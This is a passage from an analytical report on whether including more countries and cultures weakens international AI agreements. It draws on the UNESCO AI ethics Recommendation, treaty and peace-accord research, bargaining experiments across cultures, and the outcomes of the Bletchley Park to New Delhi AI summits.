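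This result suggests that including more cultures need not weaken human rights. Most of the governments present were non-Western, and they kept a sentence that puts rights above custom. Human rights also became more prominent elsewhere in the text. In April 2021, the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital (2021) complained that the relationship between ethics and human rights was unclear. By the end of June, governments had insisted that human rights law comes first and that ethical principles only provide guidance. The organisation may have contributed to this change, but several governments shared its concern.

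#### Japan and legal personality

Paragraph 68 advises governments not to give AI systems legal personality, which would let a system own property or be sued in its own name, as a company can. This advice had strong support because it keeps people and companies responsible for what their systems do. Japan commented that it was important to keep the discussion open, since countries had not reached a consensus and the question might matter in future.

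The reason Japan gave was about the state of international law, and a cautious lawyer from any country could have given it. It need not reflect Japanese culture, though writers often connect Japan's fondness for robots with Shinto, in which objects and places can have spirits. Japan's government had also paid for the staff's working paper and supported the second formal session, but it still didn't get the sentence changed.

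### Whether the negotiation weakened the text

Comparing the experts' draft of September 2020 with the adopted text gives only partial support to critics of inclusion, who would expect the text to get weaker as more governments joined in.

| Subject | September 2020 | November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions made with algorithms | People "have the right to be aware" of them | People "should be fully informed" of them, and should be able to ask a designated person to review and correct a decision that affects their rights |
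| Help for poorer countries | Advanced countries have an "obligation of solidarity" | They have a "responsibility of solidarity" |
| UNESCO's assessments of countries | For member states | For "interested" member states |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Not in the paragraph on proportionate use | AI systems should not be used for either |
| Holding developers to account | Oversight and impact assessment | The same, plus audits and protection for whistle-blowers |
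| Indigenous peoples' data | Not in the paragraph on participation | Respect for indigenous peoples' "self-governance of their data" |

The first three changes softened the legal language. Some governments wanted to use the word "right" only for rights already in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so they removed it from the sentence about algorithms. But the same passage became more specific about what a person should be able to do. If an algorithm wrongly refuses someone a benefit, an official who can correct the mistake would help them more than an abstract right to know about it.

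The last three changes made the text stronger or broader. The change on indigenous data is a second example of a cultural perspective entering the text, since it resembles the view of Māori data as a treasure that carries obligations. The sentence on social scoring may instead have come from European delegates, because the European Commission had proposed a law that would ban some forms of social scoring in April 2021, five days before UNESCO's first formal session.

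None of this shows what a smaller group would have written. The experts, UNESCO's staff and the governments all worked on the text during those fourteen months, and any of them could have made the changes. But the adopted text is not vaguer throughout, which suggests that adding participants doesn't always make promises vaguer.

### What governments have done since

It is up to governments to carry out the adopted text. In their working paper, the staff expected members to report on their progress about every four years, starting around 2025. UNESCO also developed a readiness assessment, in which a country reviews its laws, skills, infrastructure and institutions for dealing with AI. By 2025 UNESCO counted roughly 70 countries that had started or finished one.

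A finished assessment shows that a government has reviewed its own situation, and new policy sometimes follows. Chile was one of the first countries to complete one, and in May 2024 its government published an updated national AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress. The assessment may have helped, but the bill sorts AI systems by risk much as the EU's AI Act does, so European influence is at least as good an explanation. Governments also volunteer for these assessments, and those that do are likely to have been planning to act anyway. To find out whether the Recommendation made a difference, researchers would have to compare participating countries with similar ones that didn't take part.

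The sentence on mass surveillance is a harder test because it rules out a practice. China was among the countries that adopted the Recommendation, and its police have continued to use facial recognition on a very large scale. Other members have such systems too. The Recommendation doesn't define mass surveillance, so any of these governments can claim that its cameras serve another purpose.

Paragraph 23 cannot be tested even that way. It doesn't specify who must act or what they must do, so it fails all five tests of a practical agreement. If a health ministry cancelled a chatbot because it was cutting old people off from their neighbours, the decision would be consistent with the paragraph, but unless officials cited the paragraph, nobody could tell whether it had influenced the decision.

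## What research on other negotiations shows about inclusion and cultural difference

UNESCO's Recommendation bound governments to very little. Agreements to cut tariffs, stop pollution or end a civil war require more, and researchers have compared hundreds of them. Psychologists have run experiments on how people bargain with someone from another country. Little of this research concerns AI, but it covers enough cases to make comparisons, whereas there have been too few AI summits to do so.

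### Why a wider agreement may require less

In this invented example, five countries, A to E, are negotiating a rule that outside inspectors must test some share of each country's most advanced AI models before release. Country A would accept a rule of up to 80 percent, B up to 60, C up to 50, D up to 20 and E up to 10. If the same rule has to apply to all five and any of them can refuse, the strictest rule they can agree on is 10 percent. If A, B and C form a club without D and E, they can agree on 50 percent.

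Under the club's rule, inspectors would test half of the members' frontier models, five times the share tested under the wide agreement, but none from D or E. The wide agreement includes all five countries, so inspectors would test 10 percent of all frontier models. The club's inspections would cover more of the world's frontier models than that only if its members build more than a fifth of them.

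The best size for the club therefore depends on who builds the models. The table gives the results for two cases. In case 1, A builds 30 percent of frontier models; B, C and D build 20 percent each; and E builds 10 percent. In case 2, D builds 70 percent, E builds 15 percent, and the other three build 5 percent each.

| Members | Strictest common rule | Share of all frontier models tested, case 1 | Share tested, case 2 |
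|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 24% | 4% |
| A and B | 60% | 30% | 6% |
| A, B and C | 50% | 35% | 7.5% |
| A, B, C and D | 20% | 18% | 17% |
| All five | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In case 1, the club of three does best, and admitting D would roughly halve the amount of testing. In case 2, an agreement without D would not cover most of the world's frontier AI, so it is worth weakening the rule to get D to join.

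Admitting E reduces testing in both cases, but only because E is reluctant. A sixth country that would accept 60 percent could join the club of three without weakening its rule. With AI, the newcomers may be less reluctant than the existing members, contrary to what people who worry about dilution tend to assume. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models, so those two governments have the most to lose from a strict rule. Kenya has no frontier developers to protect and could probably accept strict testing without losing much, unless it feared that testing would make AI more expensive for Kenyans.

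The multiplication also gives every model equal weight. If one untested model could help someone make a pathogen, a country that builds only 5 percent of frontier models might still matter a lot. Companies could also move to escape the rule. If developers left for D and E and the club's share in case 1 fell from 70 to 15 percent, the club would test only 7.5 percent of all models, a smaller share than under the wide agreement.

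Negotiators can avoid some of the trade-off with two rules. In case 1, if A, B and C test half their models and D and E test a tenth of theirs, inspectors reach 38 percent of the total, more than under any single rule in the table. Velasco and colleagues' proposal to split the AI summits into two tracks follows a similar logic.

### Trading one issue for another

Countries D and E might also accept a stricter rule if they got something else in return. This is called issue linkage, and it can make a wide agreement deeper. Suppose a country loses one unit of value for each percentage point above its limit, so D would lose 30 units and E 40 under a 50 percent rule. A, B and C offer them access to computing power, which D values at 35 units and E at 45. Together, A, B and C give up 60 units to provide it but gain 90 from bringing D and E under the rule.

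D and E each end up 5 units better off, and the providers end up 30 units better off in total. Inspectors now test half of all frontier models, whoever builds them. The deal works because D and E gain more from the computing power than the providers lose by sharing it. It would fail if the providers thought that sharing it endangered their security and put their loss at 100 units. The United States has treated sales of its best chips to China roughly as this kind of security risk, so access to AI may be easier to use in bargaining with other countries at the UN.

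In 1990, members of the treaty to protect the ozone layer agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries replace ozone-damaging chemicals. China joined the treaty the following year and India the year after. The fund may not have been their only reason for joining, because the treaty also restricted trade.

Systematic evidence on linkage is rare because records of failed negotiations are harder to find than treaties. Paul Poast collected both for *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012), a study of alliance negotiations in Europe between 1860 and 1945. Offers to link an alliance to trade made agreement substantially more likely. Most of the alliances had only a few members, though, and linked deals become more complicated as more countries join. According to Thompson and Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, offering every state the same terms gives some states more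 incentive than they need to comply, while separate deals take more negotiating. In the invented example, A, B and C save a lot by paying only D and E.

Linkage can also cause an entire negotiation to fail. In the Doha round of world trade talks, which began in 2001, members followed the principle that nothing was agreed until everything was. This meant each country could offset losses on one subject with gains on another, but a deadlock over farming could hold up everything else. Members had effectively given up on the round by the end of 2015.

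### Whether everyone has to promise the same thing

The academic debate about breadth and depth grew out of an argument over why countries usually obey treaties. In the early 1990s, some scholars observed that compliance was high despite little enforcement, and concluded that enforcement mattered less than people thought. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states mostly sign treaties they expect to find easy. They compared this to a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music.

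In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to reduce them. The larger the reduction, the more each country could gain by cheating. A 5 percent cut holds if each country would punish cheating by raising its tariffs again for two periods. Even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of much more than 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they chose, but the model makes a convincing case that many countries sharing a modest promise without any enforcement is little evidence that they would keep a demanding one.

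Downs and colleagues cite the Mediterranean Plan, an agreement to protect the sea from pollution, as a warning about consensus. They write that its members reached agreement by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, and that pollution then increased. This is only one case, and a smaller group might not have done better if the worst polluters had stayed out.

They also describe a case in which a wide agreement became more effective without losing members. From 1954 to 1978, an international treaty limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea. Few tankers obeyed, and those that didn't were hard to catch. The negotiators then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, so that they would no longer discharge oily water. Inspectors in port could see whether a ship had the tanks, and the port could detain a ship without them, at a cost to the operator of about $20,000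 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. In terms of the five tests of a practical agreement, the negotiators replaced a rule that outsiders could hardly check with one that they could.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, questioned whether agreements with more members have to be shallower. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom had imagined eleven states, ranked from most to least keen on cooperation, voting on a single policy for all members. Under simple majority voting, the sixth state's preference wins if all eleven join, but the third state's preference wins if only the five keenest join, which makes the agreement deeper. Gilligan pointed out that this result depends on every member adopting the same policy. Many treaties, including the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, give countries different targets.

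Gilligan gives a numerical example in which five countries share a pollution problem. Without a treaty, countries 1 to 4 would each emit 1 unit and country 5 would emit 2. Country 1 proposes a treaty that can set a different limit for each member.

| | Country 1 | Countries 2, 3 and 4, each | Country 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Treaty without country 5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 3.47 |
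| Treaty with all five | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.18 |

Country 5 makes the smallest proportional cut, but countries 2 to 4 cut more when it is included because they gain so much from its reduction that they are willing to do more in exchange. An agreement that excludes this reluctant country therefore covers fewer countries and achieves smaller cuts.

The result depends on the assumption that if any invited country refuses, there is no treaty that round and bargaining continues. Gilligan acknowledges that this is a limitation. Country 5 would prefer to stay out and benefit from the others' cuts, but refusing only delays the agreement. At AI summits, by contrast, the other countries can issue a text without those that refuse, as they did in Paris.

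Governments can apply Gilligan's idea to some AI rules more easily than others. They could agree that countries with frontier developers will inspect models while others report incidents, much as the Kyoto Protocol gave countries different targets. A technical standard would be harder to vary, since everyone is meant to use the same one. Rivals may also refuse unequal limits on AI for the same reason they refuse unequal limits on weapons.

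### What 211 environmental treaties show

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested the trade-off on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They checked each text for features such as numerical targets, monitoring or help for poorer members. They then counted how many countries had ratified each agreement by 2006, which ranged from 1 to 180, and controlled for its subject and how long it had been open.

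| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer | Yes |
| Monitoring | 6% more | No |
| Enforcement | 6% more | No |
| A way to settle disputes | 29% more | Yes |
| Assistance for any member | 79% more | Yes |
| Assistance for developing countries | 648% more | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer | Yes |

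Specific targets seemed to deter countries from ratifying, but monitoring and enforcement didn't. Assistance for developing countries had by far the largest association with ratification, an increase of 648 percent. With an increase that large, a treaty that would otherwise have attracted 20 countries would attract about 150. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that negotiators don't necessarily have to weaken a treaty to get more countries to join.

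That conclusion needs some caution because, as the researchers accept, the monitoring and enforcement provisions may have been too weak to deter countries. They recorded only whether a treaty had such provisions, because they couldn't reliably grade their strength. Negotiators may also have removed unpopular targets before the treaty opened for ratification. In that case, the remaining targets are the ones countries found easiest to accept, and the true deterrent effect is probably larger than 30 percent.

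The figure for assistance is probably too high for a similar reason. People who design a treaty for the whole world are more likely to include money for poor countries, so some of those treaties would have attracted many members anyway. But the association was stronger among the poorest countries, as one would expect if the money did help. This fits the example of computing power for D and E, but it is not a reason to expect a fund for AI to multiply membership by seven.

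Bernauer and colleagues test whether a treaty's content affects how many countries join, while advocates and critics of inclusion in AI diplomacy want to know whether the number of countries negotiating affects the content. A treaty with strong monitoring and many members shows that breadth and depth can go together, but the members may have joined after a much smaller group wrote it.

These results apply better to the Council of Europe's AI treaty than to the summit declarations, because a legislature considering ratification has a reason to study the treaty's obligations. A leader deciding whether to sign a non-binding declaration has less reason to study the text, and may care more about who else is signing or what the host government would think of a refusal.

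#### Trade rules as membership grew

Trade provides better evidence for a trade-off. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), negotiated by 23 countries, began operating in 1948, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in 1995. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, 2021) estimated how much more members traded with each other than their sizes, distance and other circumstances would predict. The published version, by Bearce and Eldredge, reports that both institutions increased trade most when they had the fewest members, and that the effect shrank as more countries joined until it was no longer statistically significant.

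Bearce and colleagues blame consensus decision-making, which made new rules difficult to agree, so governments that had promised to cut tariffs could protect their industries in other ways. Under the GATT, a country that lost a dispute could also block the ruling against it. The WTO ended that veto, but any member could still block the appointment of appeal judges. The United States, a founding member, did so repeatedly, and by December 2019 the appeals body had only one judge left, too few to hear a case.

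Membership also grew over time, so its effect is hard to separate from that of everything else that changed. Tariffs were very high after the Second World War, and the first members could make large, easy cuts. Later members faced harder problems such as farm subsidies, and a group of 23 might have struggled with those too. Bearce and colleagues also note that most earlier studies, which compared institutions instead of following one as it grew, found little evidence of a trade-off.

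In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that the trade-off between breadth and depth appears when a large group negotiates its first trade agreement, because the members want such different things, but not in follow-up agreements. The AI summits resemble a series of first agreements, since the guests, host and agenda change each time. A permanent group with a stable membership might be able to include more members without weakening its agreements as much.

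A shallow agreement isn't always the worse choice. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* uses a theoretical model to compare loose agreements that many countries join for a short time with demanding ones that a few countries keep for longer. In the model, the loose agreements produce greater total welfare and leave no country worse off. This fits a problem like climate change, where many countries' small efforts add up. It fits AI less well if the danger comes from a few very advanced systems.

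### Peace agreements and civil society

Research on civil wars deals with a different kind of inclusion, that of civil society groups in peace accords. Governments and rebels have usually negotiated peace without religious groups, women's organisations and human rights groups, whose members also have to live with the result. *Anchoring the Peace* (Nilsson, 2012) was the first statistical study of whether peace is more likely to last when the accord includes such groups, and it used all peace agreements since the Cold War.

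Nilsson found that the risk of peace failing was 64 percent lower when civil society was included in the accord. If half of the accords without civil society broke down within five years, a reduction of that size would mean that about 22 percent of those with it did. The association was especially strong in countries that weren't democracies, where the negotiators had less claim to speak for the public. It remained after Nilsson accounted for economic development and the length and intensity of the war, according to a summary published by Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding organisation.

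These figures don't show that inclusion caused peace to last, because nobody chose the inclusive talks at random. A country with strong civic groups may be more likely both to include them in an accord and to stay peaceful. Leaders who sincerely want peace may also be more willing to let critics in. A research brief from the Folke Bernadotte Academy, a Swedish government agency, describes how protests and other street action can help bring about inclusive talks. Where that happens, the strength of the movement might explain both the inclusion and the peace. But if mediators turn to civil society mainly when a conflict is too bitter for the armed groups to settle alone, Nilsson's figures would understate the benefit of inclusion.

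*Pushing the doors open*, a study of protest and inclusion, uses Sudan as its example. Civic organisations there helped to topple President Omar al-Bashir in 2019, and their success in mobilising people won them a place in negotiations. But the groups they had to bargain with still had the weapons. The army seized power again in 2021 and went to war with a rival armed force in 2023.

Including more people also has disadvantages. For example, a mediator who gives twenty organisations a seat may need months to hear them all while the fighting continues. *Civil Society and Peace Negotiations* (Wanis-St. John and Kew, 2008) accepts that excluding civic groups may streamline talks, but argues against it. A later research review, *Impact of civil society on peace agreements* (Nilsson, 2026), also discusses both advantages and disadvantages of including them.

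Newcomers' influence probably matters more than their number. *Making Women Count – Not Just Counting Women* (2016), by Thania Paffenholz and colleagues, examined women's groups in 40 peace and political transition processes. When those groups had strong influence, the negotiators almost always reached an agreement and were more likely to carry it out. Women's presence alone made much less difference. This finding has the same selection problem, since groups may gain influence more easily when talks are already going well, but it matches UNESCO's experience with its drafting panel.

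The peace research applies to AI summits only loosely. It deals with adding citizens to talks between armed groups, whereas most of the debate about summits is about adding governments. People who feel they own a peace accord can help keep it by reporting violations or refusing to fight. The nearest equivalents in AI are perhaps the engineers and regulators who would carry out an agreement, and a summit could include them without adding any countries. It is also much easier to tell whether a war has restarted than whether governments have kept a promise to cooperate on AI.

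### Bargaining across cultures in experiments

The studies of treaties and peace accords don't separate culture from interests. Psychologists can separate the two by assigning people invented interests and varying who bargains with whom.

In *Inter- and Intracultural Negotiation* (1998), Jeanne Brett and Tetsushi Okumura used an exercise in which one person played a film company selling the rights to a children's cartoon and the other played a television station that wanted to buy them. They had to agree on the price, how many times the station could show each episode, and when it would pay. The station cared more about repeat showings and the film company about early payment, so both could gain if each gave way on the point it cared less about. They could also make a deal over a second cartoon, on which their interests were compatible.

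The two sides' combined points measure their joint gains. Haggling over the price only moved points from one side to the other. To increase the total, negotiators had to find out what the other side cared about.

Brett and Okumura compared 47 negotiations between two Americans, 18 between two Japanese people and 30 between an American and a Japanese person. The mixed pairs achieved lower joint gains than either other group and understood each other's priorities less well. Each role had the same invented interests in all three groups, so a greater conflict of interests can't explain the mixed pairs' results.

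In *Negotiation Behavior When Cultures Collide* (2001), Wendi Adair, Okumura and Brett looked for the cause by analysing what such negotiators said to each other. Americans tended to exchange information directly, by asking about priorities and stating their own. When Japanese negotiators bargained with each other, they relied more on indirect information, such as what a series of offers implied about the other side's priorities, and tried more often to influence each other. Each approach worked when both negotiators came from the same country. In the mixed pairs, the Japanese negotiators adapted towards the American style, but the pairs still missed gains that same-country pairs found.

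So adapting to the other side's style may not be enough. An American may not notice information that a Japanese partner conveys through offers, and a Japanese negotiator may use an unfamiliar style less well than someone with years of practice. Language may also explain part of the result, because the mixed pairs bargained in English. Other differences between the participants could have mattered too, since researchers can't randomly assign nationality.

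#### Whether skill can close the gap

In *The Culturally Intelligent Negotiator* (2010), Lynn Imai and Michele Gelfand studied one possible remedy, cultural intelligence, which is the ability to adapt to unfamiliar cultures. They analysed negotiations among 124 American and East Asian participants who had rated their own cultural intelligence a week earlier. Pairs with higher scores cooperated more and shared more useful information, which in turn predicted higher joint gains. The lower score in each pair predicted the pair's behaviour better than the higher score did, so a host government can't solve the problem by training only its own team.

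In a smaller 2015 study, Kevin Groves, Ann Feyerherm and Minhua Gu found that cultural intelligence also predicted how well 113 working business students negotiated across cultures. Neither study shows that training would help, because the researchers measured an ability that people already had, and people who rate themselves highly may differ in other ways. Imai and Gelfand checked several other explanations, including general intelligence, personality and international experience, and cultural intelligence still predicted cooperation.

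Nobody seems to have repeated the 1998 experiment exactly with a large sample, but related studies suggest that its result depends on circumstances. In *The Dynamics of Consensus Building in Intracultural and Intercultural Negotiations* (2012), Leigh Anne Liu and colleagues found that American and Chinese negotiators were generally more likely to come to see the negotiation in the same way when paired with someone from their own country. But mixed pairs suffered more when people wanted a quick, definite answer, and benefited more when people cared about saving face. Liu and colleagues concluded that consensus isn't always harder to reach across cultures.

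In a much larger experiment, Angelo Romano and colleagues had 18,411 people in 42 countries play a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do best jointly if both cooperate but each is tempted not to. *National Parochialism Is Ubiquitous Across 42 Nations Around the World* (2021) reports that people cooperated more with partners from their own country, and that this preference was no stronger when the other country was culturally more distant. If this applies to negotiations, a Korean may be as wary of a Japanese partner as of a Brazilian one, and some of what looks like a clash of cultures may be favouritism towards people from one's own country. The game involved no conversation, though, so it can't show whether culture makes people misunderstand each other.

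### From two bargainers to a summit

Most people in these experiments were students or managers with no government behind them. Experienced diplomats probably handle cultural differences better, since many have lived abroad and work with interpreters. But experience doesn't make people purely calculating. For *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining* (2014), Brad LeVeck and colleagues had 102 policy and business leaders play a game in which one player offers another a share of some money, and neither gets anything if the second refuses. The leaders were more likely than students or the general public to refuse a low offer. Delegates from a small country might similarly reject an AI agreement they considered unfair, even if it would benefit them slightly.

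Diplomats also act on instructions. The television buyer in the experiment could decide at once to trade early payment for more repeats, but a diplomat who spots a similar trade between safety tests and computing power may first have to consult the foreign, trade and defence ministries. Mutual understanding between negotiators would still help, but it can't produce a deal that their ministries won't allow, and at a summit it often comes too late to change the text.

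Governments may also appoint people whose views differ from their own. *Strategic Delegation in the Formation of Modest International Environmental Agreements* (2020) models a government that decides whether to join a climate agreement and then lets an agent choose its emissions. In the model, the government has a reason to pick an agent who cares less about the climate than it does, and this cancels out the attempt to attract more members by making the agreement less demanding. Something similar could happen if a government signed an AI declaration and then gave responsibility for it to a ministry that mainly wanted to attract investment.

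The number of parties is an even bigger difference. Two negotiators have one relationship to manage. The 28 countries that signed at Bletchley Park formed 378 possible pairs, and the 87 at New Delhi formed 3,741. Nobody can explore every pair's priorities in a few days, so countries rely on blocs, written drafts and a chair. Having more countries involved can make cultural misunderstandings less damaging, because a third country may notice a trade that two others have missed, but it also leaves each country less time to explain itself.

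Having to satisfy everyone can lead people to look harder for such trades. In *Group Negotiation* (1988), by Leigh Thompson, Elizabeth Mannix and Max Bazerman, groups of three that needed unanimity reached agreements with higher joint gains than groups that could decide by majority, probably because two people with a majority could settle without finding out what the third needed. This suggests that a veto doesn't always lead to the weakest common position. But the result may not apply to 87 governments, which can't discuss everyone's priorities in an hour as three people can.

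The experiments also leave out the main benefit that advocates expect from inclusion. Brett and Okumura gave their participants all the facts and priorities for their roles, so the American and Japanese film sellers differed only in how they negotiated. This was a good way to measure how much cultural differences hinder negotiation, but it meant that nobody could contribute new knowledge, as the person who tested an app in Khmer could.

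## What the AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi show

Negotiators at the AI summits, unlike those in a laboratory, represent real governments and know things about their own countries that the others don't. The four summits differ in too many ways to establish whether including cultural and regional perspectives changes what is agreed, but anyone can compare the texts, and by late 2026 enough time had passed to see what became of the main promises.

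The scores in this table rate the most specific promise in each text that governments signed. They are based on the five tests of a practical agreement: a named actor, a specific act, a deadline, a means of checking, and evidence that the act was done.

| Summit and host | Countries endorsing | United States | China | Main outputs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park 2023, United Kingdom | 28 | In | In | Declaration on the risks of the most capable systems, an international scientific report, the first safety institutes | 1 |
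| Seoul 2024, South Korea with the United Kingdom | 10 (leaders), 27 (ministers) | In | Out | Company safety commitments, a plan for a network of institutes | 1 (leaders), 3 (ministers) |
| Paris 2025, France with India | 58 | Out | In | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, a charter on AI in the public interest | 1 |
| New Delhi 2026, India | 90 on the latest list | In | In | Declaration on sharing AI's benefits, a set of voluntary initiatives, a company pledge | 1 |

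The four main declarations each score one point because the signatories promise something in their own name, but none combines a specific act with a date. The Bletchley Park declaration, with 28 countries, scored no better than the New Delhi declaration, with 90, so it is hard to argue that wider participation made the declarations weaker. The ministers at Seoul scored higher because they aimed to develop proposals on risk thresholds before the next summit, although they did not commit to publishing them.

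The summit declarations changed much more in subject than in score. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the research centre Carnegie India, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) counted 15 references to "AI safety" in the declaration from Bletchley Park, 14 in Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi. The count shows that governments stopped presenting safety as the purpose of the summits, though it doesn't measure how much the declarations require of anyone.

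### What became of the most concrete promises

The summits' most reliable product has been the International AI Safety Report. Governments at Bletchley Park backed a regular review of the science, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit and the first full report before Paris. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), Bengio presented the second full report in New Delhi. It covers what general-purpose AI can do, including systems that act on their own, and methods for managing its risks. One such method is the "if-then" commitment, in which a company promises in advance to add a specific safeguard if its model proves to have a specific dangerous ability.

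About thirty governments nominated advisers for the report. This broad project probably succeeded because independent scientists wrote the text and governments could take part without accepting a policy. That also means no government has to act on the findings.

Velasco and colleagues argue that the regular calendar of summits was essential to the company commitments made at Seoul, since companies that made a promise there had to show the result in Paris nine months later. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Ten of the original sixteen signatories were on that list, including South Korea's Naver and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, but China's Zhipu was not. Zhipu may have published something that METR didn't count, or done so since, but its signature is better evidence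 that a Chinese firm would make the same promise as its American rivals than that it kept the promise.

The sixteen companies' voluntary pledge also influenced rules in the EU's 27-country market. Velasco and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on it.

#### The thresholds that never came

The promise that governments made for themselves at Seoul fared much worse. They were supposed to define at Paris the levels of risk that would call for an international response, but according to TVC News the summit "went the other way". Before the summit, Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft of the Paris statement, dated 30 January 2025, that barely mentioned the risks of AI. In the final version, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories commend the earlier summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". Britain refused to sign,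 partly because it thought the text did too little on national security. Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity.

The ministers had named a specific action and a deadline, but nothing happened when the deadline passed. They had no secretariat to remind them, and the next summit's host had different priorities.

#### The safety institutes

The UK and the United States announced government institutes for testing advanced AI around the time of the Bletchley summit, and Singapore, Japan, the EU and others followed. These bodies have lasted, but their work has changed. Days after the Paris summit, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Singh and colleagues describe a shift from subjects such as bias to national security threats such as cyberattacks and biological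 weapons.

The international network that leaders called for at Seoul has survived too, and its members ran the ten-language test that Singapore led. Brookings reported in March 2026 that the American centre was still convening it. The network has also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Officials working together on testing seem to have found it easier to keep going through changes of government than ministers who had to agree on policy.

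### What India put into the New Delhi declaration

India gave the parts of its summit Sanskrit names. The three themes of people, planet and progress were *sutras*, or guiding threads, and the seven working groups were *chakras*, or wheels. The final declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), opens with a motto translated in the text as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". The passage on access to AI resources invokes *Vasudhaiva Kutumbakam*, "the world is one family".

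India's mottoes are the clearest case of a host's culture reaching the text of an AI summit. UNESCO's drafters had used an African idea without naming it, whereas the mottoes appear in their original language, and 89 other countries endorsed them. The mottoes were easier to get accepted than most amendments because India was writing the first draft and no other country had to concede anything. Diplomats were also familiar with "one family", which India had used as a slogan when it chaired the G20 in 2023.

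Taken seriously, the idea of the world as a family could require countries with plenty of computing power to share it. But in the sentence after the motto, the signatories only "recognize the importance" of making AI resources more affordable.

In *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, written for a New Delhi think tank a month before the summit, Lele and Pradhan (2026) called India's approach culturally grounded and focused on inclusion. They also wanted outcomes that suited India's strategic interests. The two are compatible, but together they make it hard to explain India's emphasis on access by culture alone. India has plenty of engineers but too few advanced chips, and would probably have asked for access even without a cultural reason to do so.

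Access did reach the text, in the sense that most of the declaration is about it. These are the initiatives under each of the seven pillars:

| Pillar | Initiative | What the signatories do |
|---|---|---|
| AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Take note of it as voluntary and non-binding |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses of AI | Take note of it as voluntary |
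| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools and benchmarks | Recognise its development as voluntary and non-binding |
| Science | A network of scientific institutions | Take note of it as voluntary |
| Social empowerment | A platform for sharing knowledge | Take note of its development as voluntary |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers, and a playbook | Take note of the playbook and the voluntary principles |
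| Resilience and efficiency | Principles for energy-efficient AI, and a playbook | Recognise the voluntary principles as a guide, and take note of the playbook |

The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times in about two pages. Even so, many governments that took note of the charter on access did not join it. Singh and colleagues counted 25 countries and organisations that had endorsed the charter, compared with 92 for the declaration.

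The Global AI Impact Commons may be the most useful of the seven. It records what each project achieved and what staff, money and equipment it needed, so that officials elsewhere can judge whether to copy it. According to one entry, Adalat AI, a tool used in Indian courtrooms, could work in African countries that share India's common-law history, and courts there are now trying it. Singh and colleagues warn that the collection will become outdated without permanent funding and staff, and they would like it to include failures. (Carnegie India helped create the Commons, so it has some stake in it.) A court official in Nairobi could learn something from the Commons that nobody at Bletchley Park would have thought to offer, but sharing it didn't require an agreement among 90 governments.

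### When the bargaining happened

Countries negotiated the substance of the declaration before they met in New Delhi. The 10 February draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is almost identical to the text that India released on 21 February. Editors changed "complimentarily" to "complementarity" and "will work to fostering" to "will work to foster", added a comma, and filled in the names of the signatories. A copy from 13 February, the Council's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), has the same wording as the 10 February draft.

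Any real bargaining must have happened earlier, and EU documents indicate roughly when. The Council of the European Union's *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions* (2026), dated 15 January, records that the European Commission planned to start talks on a declaration. On 29 January, member states were due to exchange views on the summit, according to the Council of the European Union's *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda* (2026). The draft that reached them on 10 February was already marked "revised". The EU, with 27 governments and a large staff, therefore had less than four weeks to influence the text. A small foreign ministry that received the draft at the same time would have had to respond quickly.

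Two new names are the one clue to what changed before 10 February. India's working group on the subject was called "Safe and Trusted AI" and proposed an "AI Safety Commons", but the February draft has the heading "Secure and Trusted AI" and calls the platform the "Trusted AI Commons". The United States may well have pushed for the new names, since it had removed "safety" from the name of its own institute eight months earlier. But India could also have chosen them unprompted, either to avoid an argument with Washington or because it wanted to talk about other things.

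#### Collecting signatures

With the wording settled, the organisers spent the last days of the summit seeking more signatories. They had been expected to publish the declaration on Friday 20 February. That day India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that more than 70 countries had signed and that he hoped to pass 80. "We are just trying to maximize the number," he said, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026).

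Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the list stood at 86 countries and two organisations when the declaration came out. It has since grown to 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund for agriculture. It includes both Russia and Ukraine, and both Iran and Israel.

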